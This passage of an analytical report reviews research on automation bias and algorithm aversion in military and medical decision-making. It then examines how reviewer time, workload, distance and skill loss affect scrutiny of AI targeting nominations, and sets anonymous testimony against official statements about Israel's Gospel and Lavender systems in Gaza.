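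Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's knowledge of AI. They estimated that someone with no AI background would switch answers after the algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

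The curve is limited evidence of automation bias because it includes every switch, even those that corrected a mistake. A low rate could therefore reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The upper end of the curve also depends on relatively few people. The highest recorded score on the AI background index was 0.86, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

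Many participants could barely do the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and participants with no correct practice answers changed their minds after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

### Cadets and civilians

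Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To distinguish helpful from harmful switching, they looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide.

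The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 such rounds, or 3.9 per cent, and the civilians in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. In a second analysis, which used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Both are roughly double the earlier figures because about half of the advice was wrong.

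The last row of the table is a rough estimate of how often people who had the right answer abandoned it because of wrong advice. Even the second pair does not measure this, because it includes people who were already wrong. With only two possible answers, wrong advice agreed with theirs and could not mislead them further.

| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
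| Only those with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those where wrong advice contradicted a right first answer (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The estimate assumes that exactly half of the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, when cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. Those rounds had no time limit, so the true figures could be quite different. But if the civilians' first answers were less accurate than the cadets', the civilians had fewer right answers to abandon, and the published figures understate the gap between the groups.

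Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful because they count advice as followed only when a person switches to it. A cadet who gave the correct answer, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it apparently counts as having rejected correct advice. If half of the advice was correct, 45 per cent of all rounds is about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Few people can have been that averse to it, and many probably had no need to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

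The finding about wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped. The cadets knew more about AI and were more excited about it than the civilians, but were less likely to believe it is more accurate than people. They also responded to evidence of reliability, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

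The cadets and civilians differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI tools. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, and someone who can tell the aircraft apart needs advice less. The adjusted analysis accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Cadets also differ from serving officers, who may have less recent training in AI, more experience of being wrong, or both.

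A more important limit for targeting is that participants in all three studies gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer who receives a nomination sees the system's answer first and may never form a separate one. The experiments therefore measure how often advice changes an existing judgement, not how often reviewers approve a nomination without making an independent judgement.

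### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested a different kind of advice for the Australian Army: vision AI, which is software that detects objects in video and labels them on the screen. Fifty-four trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy took part in 2024. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner protecting colleagues on reconnaissance, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips a person produced either a rifle or a camera, and in others a person had a gun or a phone. Text on the screen imitated the software's labels, which could be right, wrong or missing.

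The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 more trainees, but again found no significant effect. In the blurred clips with the rifle or camera, participants did best with wrong labels, most likely by chance. They made the right decision 72.2 per cent of the time with wrong labels, compared with 69.4 per cent with right labels and 66.7 per cent with none.

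The experiment shows that people can also fail to benefit from good advice. The camera had an unusual shape, and many participants mistook it for a weapon. In the researchers' model of the clear footage, participants given a wrong label decided correctly about 94 per cent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when that person held the camera. Replacing the wrong label with a right one had an estimated effect of zero, so correct labels apparently did not help participants avoid mistakenly shooting someone who held the camera.

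Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. This is unsurprising, because the labels were wrong half the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using labels that are 80 per cent reliable in future tests, which would show more about how soldiers treat a system that usually works.

The samples were also too small to rule out a substantial effect. In the model of the blurred clips, the chance of a right decision about an armed person in military clothing was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with none, but even that 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The results are good evidence that these trainees did not follow the labels blindly, but they do little to show that such labels make no difference.

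### Officers who prefer human intelligence

The largest military study so far also found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a decision support system from real military targeting. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, a co-author, describes the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, especially if they expected high collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

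These participants are much more like the people who would review nominations than students or online volunteers are, and they responded to a recommendation in a realistic interface. The result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply defer to machines. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated that assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, but also cautions that the result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

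The comparison does not show how often participants would catch a wrong nomination. Officers can trust a system less than they trust human analysts and still rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70 per cent of those the system recommends. If only half of the system's nominations are right, they still approve far too many of them.

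More detail does not necessarily help either. According to the study's abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which would be valuable. But if they mainly make officers as willing to accept the system's recommendation as a human one, they help when the recommendation is right and lead to more mistaken approvals when it is wrong.

American officers have expressed similar reservations in surveys. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic-level decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to judge hypothetical systems whose features vary so that researchers can work out which features matter. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes Lushenko's work on AI-enhanced weapons and other battlefield technology, in which he varied nine attributes,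 including how forces would use the technology and who would oversee it. The Brookings edition of *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

Distrust expressed in surveys is a poor guide to what officers would do with an actual recommendation. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. An officer who says in a survey that AI needs careful supervision may still passively approve the targets it nominates.

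### Bias and aversion can occur together

The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, accepting wrong advice in some cases and rejecting right advice in others, so evidence of aversion is not evidence against bias. They may distrust the system when it contradicts a familiar source and accept its advice when they have no other information.

It is hard to judge the quality of review from an approval rate without knowing which nominations were right. Suppose a system nominates 100 people, of whom 65 are fighters and 35 are civilians, and a reviewer approves 45 of the fighters and 25 of the civilians. The reviewer has rejected 20 right nominations, which looks like aversion, and accepted 25 wrong ones, which looks like bias. Of the 70 approvals, 36 per cent are wrong, slightly more than on the original list. The reviewer might still seem well calibrated, because the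 number of approvals is close to the number of fighters on the list.

The consequences of the two errors also depend on what the system advises. Accepting a wrong nomination may kill a civilian, while rejecting a correct one lets a fighter go, at least temporarily. When the advice is a warning that civilians are present, wrongly rejecting it is the more dangerous error. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner before shooting it down. Training that only made officers more suspicious of machines could therefore reduce mistaken approvals but cause officers to ignore correct warnings.

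### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues, like Horowitz and Kahn, measured how often people changed an answer. The Israeli experiments compared willingness to approve strikes on information from different sources, and Lushenko asked about trust. Someone could change answers readily and still distrust the machine or be reluctant to approve a strike on its information.

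Differences between the tasks probably also matter. Holbrook's participants had seen each symbol for a fraction of a second and could not check their memory. Students who deferred to the robot had an average confidence in their first answers of about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. The Australian trainees could watch the person on the screen themselves, and remained confident even when wrong. The West Point cadets fell in between, because they had only a few seconds but could compare the aircraft with a guide.

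Some participants could also discover more easily than others that the advice was bad. Holbrook's robot was no better than chance, but participants received no feedback during the task, so its errors were hard to notice. The Australian trainees could see when a label contradicted what was on the screen, and many then stopped trusting the system.

If these explanations are right, reliance on AI may vary within a single targeting process. An analyst who reviews a score computed from phone records cannot see whether the person is a fighter and may never find out. Holbrook's participants were in a similar position, although an analyst should have training, colleagues and perhaps a second source. A drone crew watching a street is more like the Australian gunners and may trust what it sees over a label. Deference would then be most likely during target development, when staff draw up the list.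 People at later stages would be more likely to catch a mistake, provided they look for one and have authority to stop the attack.

The experiments may also understate how much people rely on accurate systems. In most of them, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gives people good reason to be suspicious if they can detect the errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People may therefore scrutinize a targeting system less if it is right nine times in ten than if it is right half the time, although its remaining errors could still kill many people.

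### What the experiments have not tested

None of these results can be used as the detection rate in the earlier worked example. To measure that rate, researchers would have to give officers nominations with the underlying files, include a known number of wrong ones, and count how many wrong and how many right nominations the officers rejected. The Israeli experiments used the most realistic system, but their reported findings concern differences in approval. The West Point study counted errors, but its task used aircraft silhouettes that participants had already judged for themselves.

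The studies also focused on errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect errors of omission, because participants without advice had no chance to reconsider. Testing for those errors would require scenarios in which the display lacks the important fact and participants must decide on their own to look for it.

Most participants worked alone for a few minutes and knew that nobody would die. None of the experiments studied officers over weeks of reviewing target nominations from a system that had usually seemed right, or tested a chain of reviewers in which each person might assume that someone else had checked. They also did not test written summaries from language models, where a wrong inference may appear among several accurate sentences.

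## What do speed, workload and distance do to human review?

An officer who reviews nominations during a war may have hundreds waiting and other duties as well. The targeting experiments did not reproduce these pressures, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and security screening, where researchers have studied them for decades.

### Time pressure

Following a recommendation takes almost no time, but checking it can take a lot, so the check is the easiest step to skip when time is short. If people do skip it, those under a deadline would be expected to rely more on advice and to accept more wrong advice. Experiments support the first prediction better than the second.

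Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 American adults whether two photographs showed the same person, a task similar to confirming the identity of a named target. The faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. They changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of the two-second rounds and 14.8 per cent of the ten-second rounds, a small effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Some of the increase was sensible, because people made more mistakes after a shorter look and so had more to gain from the system.

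The system's wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44 per cent in the two-second rounds, 45 per cent in the five-second rounds and still by 31 per cent in the ten-second rounds. The differences between these figures were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of speed.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a judgement that had been right. That is a percentage of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher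 when the AI was wrong.

The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

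Deadlines can also make people hurry more than they need to. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without a time limit, participants took about 30 seconds per review. When they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they took about 20. If the advice came with an explanation written by a language model, the time limit made them worse at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. Officers who receive AI-written summaries could face the same problem, although the workers in the study had little at stake and people barely beat chance at the task.

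When the advice arrives may matter as much as how much time the reviewer has. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-rays of luggage under time pressure. An automated aid reduced the harm of time pressure to their performance only if its advice came after they had assessed the image. In targeting, the reviewer receives the nomination before assessing the target, which is the less favourable order.

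All these experiments compared short periods with slightly longer ones, so they cannot show how much better an officer would do with half an hour than with one minute. The case for more time in targeting is largely practical, because the checks most likely to expose a mistake, such as asking a drone crew to look or calling an aid agency, take minutes or hours.

### Workload and advice that is hard to check

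People with several tasks tend to give less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, showed this with a flight simulator. Forty participants steered the aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system missed some, and participants often failed to notice them. Participants caught malfunctions very efficiently when watching for them was their only task.

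Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found that automation bias occurred even when people had only one task. Many researchers had concluded for years that it occurred only when people had several. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was difficult to verify. Reviewing a target nomination is more like diagnosis. A warning light is easy to compare with a gauge, but an officer who wants to test a score computed from phone records has to work out what else could explain a person's calls and movements.

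*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows the extent to which incorrect advice can mislead people who have no other task. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students each received nine lists of medicines to prescribe, and every list contained one dangerous mistake. In some cases the software flagged the mistake; in others it missed the mistake and flagged a safe medicine instead.

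| Software | Dangerous mistakes missed | Safe medicines wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The first column of results shows errors of omission, which the targeting experiments largely left out. The students did better with correct alerts than with no alerts, but much worse with wrong ones.

The students had been told that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Most reviewers of nominations have no such reference to settle the question. But the students were not yet doctors, and only seven had been trained on prescribing software, so trained analysts might do better.

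Interruptions and longer lists did not significantly change the students' automation bias. This is evidence that extra work does not always make review worse. Even the short lists, with three medicines instead of eight, may have been hard enough to check that students relied on the alerts from the start. A single interruption is also much less demanding than the continuous second and third tasks in the flight simulator.

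Reducing workload will not help if the reviewer looks at the evidence and still misses the problem. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. A reviewer's assumptions can also lead them to miss an error. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of a system that treats an unusual gait as a sign of a threat and flags a disabled civilian. A reviewer who shares that assumption is unlikely to notice the mistake, even with plenty of time.

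Making advice easier to check seems to help reviewers more than telling them how confident the system is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which participants managed uninhabited vehicles with an automated adviser. They made better decisions about whether to accept its advice when they could see the reasoning behind it. Showing them the system's confidence did not improve their decisions.

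### Why people miss the errors of a reliable system

In the flight simulator, Parasuraman and colleagues also tested whether people watch a system less closely when its reliability never changes. For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the system caught stayed either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the unchanging system were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed, apparently because the changes kept the others alert.

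One likely reason is that checking stops seeming worthwhile. A reviewer who spends hours checking 50 nominations and finds nothing wrong is naturally inclined to check the next one less carefully. People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

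A system can gain this trust after a short run of correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

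Three in ten suggestions in that second group were wrong, close to the 35 per cent of wrong nominations in the earlier hypothetical example. Frequent errors therefore do not protect reviewers who don't recognise them. This is a particular danger in targeting because an officer may never find out who was in a building, whereas a radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy whether a rating was right. A system that is often wrong can therefore still seem reliable to the officer.

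A system that stops working can do less damage than one that gives wrong advice, because the analyst knows to look elsewhere. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes a simulation of environmental process control in which participants first worked with an aid that performed perfectly for several trials. The aid then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Participants whose aid disappeared took longer and lost some accuracy, while those who received wrong advice lost much more accuracy.

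Reviewers also cannot easily judge whether the advice has helped them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues of clinicians who worked on difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. The clinicians became more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### How many minutes does each nomination get?

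A simple calculation shows how much review an army has the staff to provide:

review time per nomination = (reviewers × minutes on duty) / nominations

Suppose 20 reviewers share 1,000 nominations over a 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per nomination. If two people must check each nomination separately, each check can take only 7.2 minutes. To give every nomination two half-hour checks, the army would need 84 reviewers.

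These figures assume that reviewers do nothing else for 12 hours. If meals, briefings and other duties take a third of the shift, the time for each nomination falls from 14.4 minutes to 9.6. Nominations may also arrive in bursts. If 600 of them arrive in three hours and need an answer within that time, the same 20 people have six minutes for each.

An average also does not show how a staff divides its time. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 900 straightforward nominations, they would have 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. That could be sensible if they can tell which nominations are straightforward. But if the system decides which ones are, reviewers will spend the least time checking the mistakes to which it assigned the highest confidence.

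Most importantly, the formula leaves out work done beforehand. Analysts may have studied a site for weeks before an officer spends two minutes confirming that nothing has changed. A short final check, such as the reported 20-second checks in Gaza, is much more worrying if nobody examined the person's file earlier. Strike rates, such as those reported from the war against Iran, are even less informative because they do not show how many people reviewed the targets or when they started.

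An investigator could account for earlier work by adding up the time people spent on each target at every stage. That total would be an upper limit on the time spent on human scrutiny, but it would not measure how good the scrutiny was.

### Physical distance and the screen

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in the 2000s that the design of a weapon's controls can create a "moral buffer". An operator who works with symbols on a screen is shielded from the consequences of an attack and may feel less responsible for them. Automation can strengthen the buffer, because the operator can see the decision as the computer's.

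This argument combines two kinds of distance: physical remoteness from the people under attack, and the filtering of context when a screen shows a person as a dot, a label or a score. People often cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as evidence that distance makes it easier to hurt people. About 65 per cent of his participants gave what they thought was the maximum electric shock to a man in another room, compared with 30 per cent when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. But Milgram changed both kinds of distance at once, because participants who were closer to the man also saw and heard more of his apparent suffering.

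Drone crews make it easier to separate the effect of physical distance from the effect of how much a crew sees. They may be thousands of kilometres from a target but watch him for days, see his children and keep watching after the strike to count the dead. An artillery crew 20 kilometres away usually sees none of this. If physical distance alone created a moral buffer, drone crews should be largely untroubled by their work. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and length of service, they found similar rates of mental health problems. In a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, Chappelle and colleagues (2014) found that 4.3 per cent reported substantial symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

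These studies are evidence against the stereotype that drone crews treat killing as a video game. They are much weaker evidence about how well crews make decisions, because a distressed operator may still have identified the target carelessly, and the distress may come from shift work. No one has used such data to show that drone crews make more or fewer mistakes than other crews.

Defenders of remote weapons reply that distance gives crews more time. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that an operator in no danger can evaluate a target more carefully than a pilot or soldier who may be killed by waiting. The law supports this reasoning, since a precaution that would endanger troops in a firefight may be feasible for a crew in Nevada. But the advantage disappears if the crew is protecting soldiers on the ground or has to meet a quota of strikes.

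Reviewers can also have plenty of time and still use it badly. In February 2010, an American drone crew followed three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for several hours because a special forces team on the ground feared an attack. Helicopters then struck the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. Analysts in Florida had reported seeing children, but the crew doubted this and passed on a description of older youths. A military investigation called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The crew's expectations influenced what it saw, even though it had long, detailed footage.

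For AI advice, filtered context is probably a more serious problem than physical distance. An analyst who approves a name from a list may be in the same city as the target but know only a score and a few lines of data. Moving the analyst closer would not help, but live video or a second source could. This is an inference, because none of the experiments discussed here varied physical distance and filtered context separately with real targeting staff.

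### Several approvers

In the Uruzgan strike, analysts watched the video, the drone crew passed on what the analysts said, a ground commander decided, and helicopter crews fired. Each relied on someone else for some of their information. Armies use chains of approval because a later person may catch what an earlier one missed, but people may check less carefully when they know others are checking.

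The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose one reviewer with 14.4 minutes catches 50 per cent of wrong nominations, and one with 7.2 minutes catches 40 per cent. Two reviewers with 7.2 minutes each would together catch 64 per cent if their mistakes were independent. If they both missed the same wrong nominations, they would catch only 40 per cent, and the army would have done better to give one reviewer the full 14.4 minutes.

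Experiments in aviation suggest that two reviewers often make the same mistakes. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared individuals with two-person crews in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems that the system had not reported. However, the crew members worked side by side. Reviewers who work separately, with different sources and no knowledge of each other's answers, should share fewer mistakes.

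People may also rely on a machine as they would on a colleague who has already done the work. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people looked for defects in images of circuit boards, and half of them received boards that a robot had already inspected. That half found an average of 3.3 of the last five defects, all of which the robot had missed, while the people working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent equally long searching and covered equally much of each image, so a supervisor who measured only search time would not have detected the difference.

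A targeting chain has more ranks and more formal duties than a pair of students or factory inspectors. Those duties could make each person more careful, but rank could make matters worse if a junior analyst hesitates to question a target that a senior officer seems to want, or if the senior officer takes the analyst's signature as proof of a thorough check. The risk is greatest when nobody is specifically responsible for a question, such as whether civilians have moved into the building since the last report.

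### Loss of skill

A person who stops doing a task tends to become worse at it. Analysts who build target files learn which informants exaggerate and how ordinary life can look suspicious from the air. If software assembles the files and analysts only approve them, new staff may never learn this, and analysts could become worse at recognising a wrongly nominated target.

Medicine provides some recent evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help detect growths called adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. But the study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the decline.

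Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewing a nomination consists mostly of such mental tasks.

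No comparable study has followed targeting analysts over time, and their situation differs from that of doctors and pilots. A colonoscopist gets steady practice and can often confirm a finding in the laboratory, but an analyst in peacetime may have few real targets to review and get little feedback on them. Armies can compensate with exercises that have known answers. Without them, a staff could lose the ability to catch the system's errors and have no record of the decline.

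## What does the record from Gaza show?

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, is the most widely reported case of military staff reviewing large numbers of targets nominated by machine. Most of the evidence is either anonymous testimony or official statements, and the two contradict each other on the central question of what a reviewer had to do before approving a target.

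### Three systems

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other physical objects, such as tunnels and rocket launchers, as targets. It draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. One of its algorithms searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, and a former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said analysts had once added 50 new targets in Gaza per year, whereas the machine produced 100 per day.

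By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, or about 360 per day of fighting, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The IDF said that it used Gospel to select many of its targets and that the system reduced civilian casualties. The IDF did not say how many targets it would have found without the software.

Lavender reportedly scores residents of Gaza by their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks people already on a target list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family home. In Wolf's terms, Lavender classifies and "Where's Daddy?" locates, so a mistaken attack can result from an error in either classification or location.

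### What six officers told +972 Magazine

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article that the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published with its sister site Local Call. The article is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The magazine also shared their accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so The Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

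According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice.

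The staff sampled names that the system had already selected, so the 10 per cent error rate is the share of its nominations that were wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not members. With a sample of 300, sampling error would put the true number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

The figure has worse problems than sampling error. The staff who checked the sample looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs a government. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the staff used an equally loose definition, some of the names they counted as correct belonged to civilians.

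B. also said that the army lowered the rating threshold for attacks on days without enough targets, and that at times the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. A sample drawn at one threshold gives little information about the names added at a lower one.

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Listening for a male voice could not catch these mistakes.

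### Casualty allowances and empty houses

Two officers said the army set in advance how many civilians it could kill along with each suspected junior militant, up to 15 according to one and up to 20 according to the other. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. For some senior commanders, the army reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths. According to Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser quoted by the Post, the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.

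These allowances matter more to the death toll than Lavender's error rate does. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs ten such houses, and one of the ten targets was misidentified. The strikes kill nine militants and 101 civilians. A perfect reviewer would have stopped the mistaken strike and saved 11 people. The other 90 civilians would still have died, because the army had chosen to attack the men at home and accepted that number of deaths.

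Abraham's article, republished by TRANSCEND, describes how software estimated the number of people in a house. It took the number of registered residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, a house with ten registered residents was counted as holding five people. The Post describes a similar tool that compared the number of phones near a cell tower with the district's normal population. If the tool put occupancy at 25 per cent or less, it showed a green light, which was enough to refer the strike to a commander. One soldier objected that the tool missed children without phones and people whose phones had run out of power.

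An average also cannot show which houses are empty. If 40 houses normally hold ten people each and a quarter of the residents remain, the software assigns 2.5 people to every house. But 30 houses may be empty and ten full. A strike on a full house would then fall within an allowance of five, although ten people were inside. One of Abraham's sources recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

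Information from "Where's Daddy?" could be out of date by the time of a strike. In one case, an officer learned that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. The man had moved in the meantime, but two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the target was not there. The army reportedly stopped checking whom it had killed after strikes on junior suspects. Without those checks, nobody could know whether the 90 per cent figure still held.

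The testimony is not entirely consistent. One officer said mass strikes on junior militants lasted only the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another source said "everyone" Lavender marked went into the tracking systems some weeks later. If the first officer is right, the approval came just as the mass strikes were ending. Abraham's claim that thousands of civilians died because of the program's decisions is therefore hard to assess. The 37,000 were nominations, and nobody has published how many strikes followed from them.

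### The army's reply

The fullest official account is IDF (2024), a statement that the army last updated in October 2026. It rejects as "completely false" reports that AI systems choose targets autonomously and that the army uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Gospel and Lavender as "merely tools that help intelligence analysts cross-reference existing intelligence sources". According to the statement, Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might investigate, and Lavender is a general-purpose database and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

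The statement also sets out a procedure in which a trained analyst identifies each target after independently examining the basis for any suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate it is. Commanders must assess military advantage and civilian harm for each strike rather than by category, a requirement that contradicts the reports of fixed allowances.

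The army's spokesman made similar points on social media. Space War observed that the distinction between a database of militants and a list of targets is unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The distinction would still matter if analysts really did investigate each name afresh.

The evidence that Lavender ranks people is fairly strong, although the IDF called it "simply a database" in a reply to The Guardian quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). A database that only stores and links reports would have no threshold. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine that found people who resembled known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not name the machine, but the Post's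 sources separately described Lavender as giving each person a score.

The evidence about the reviewers is weaker because the IDF's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be true if the rules were strict but officers applied them carelessly. But the officers also say that their orders did not require an independent check, which contradicts the IDF's statement.

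### The Washington Post's account

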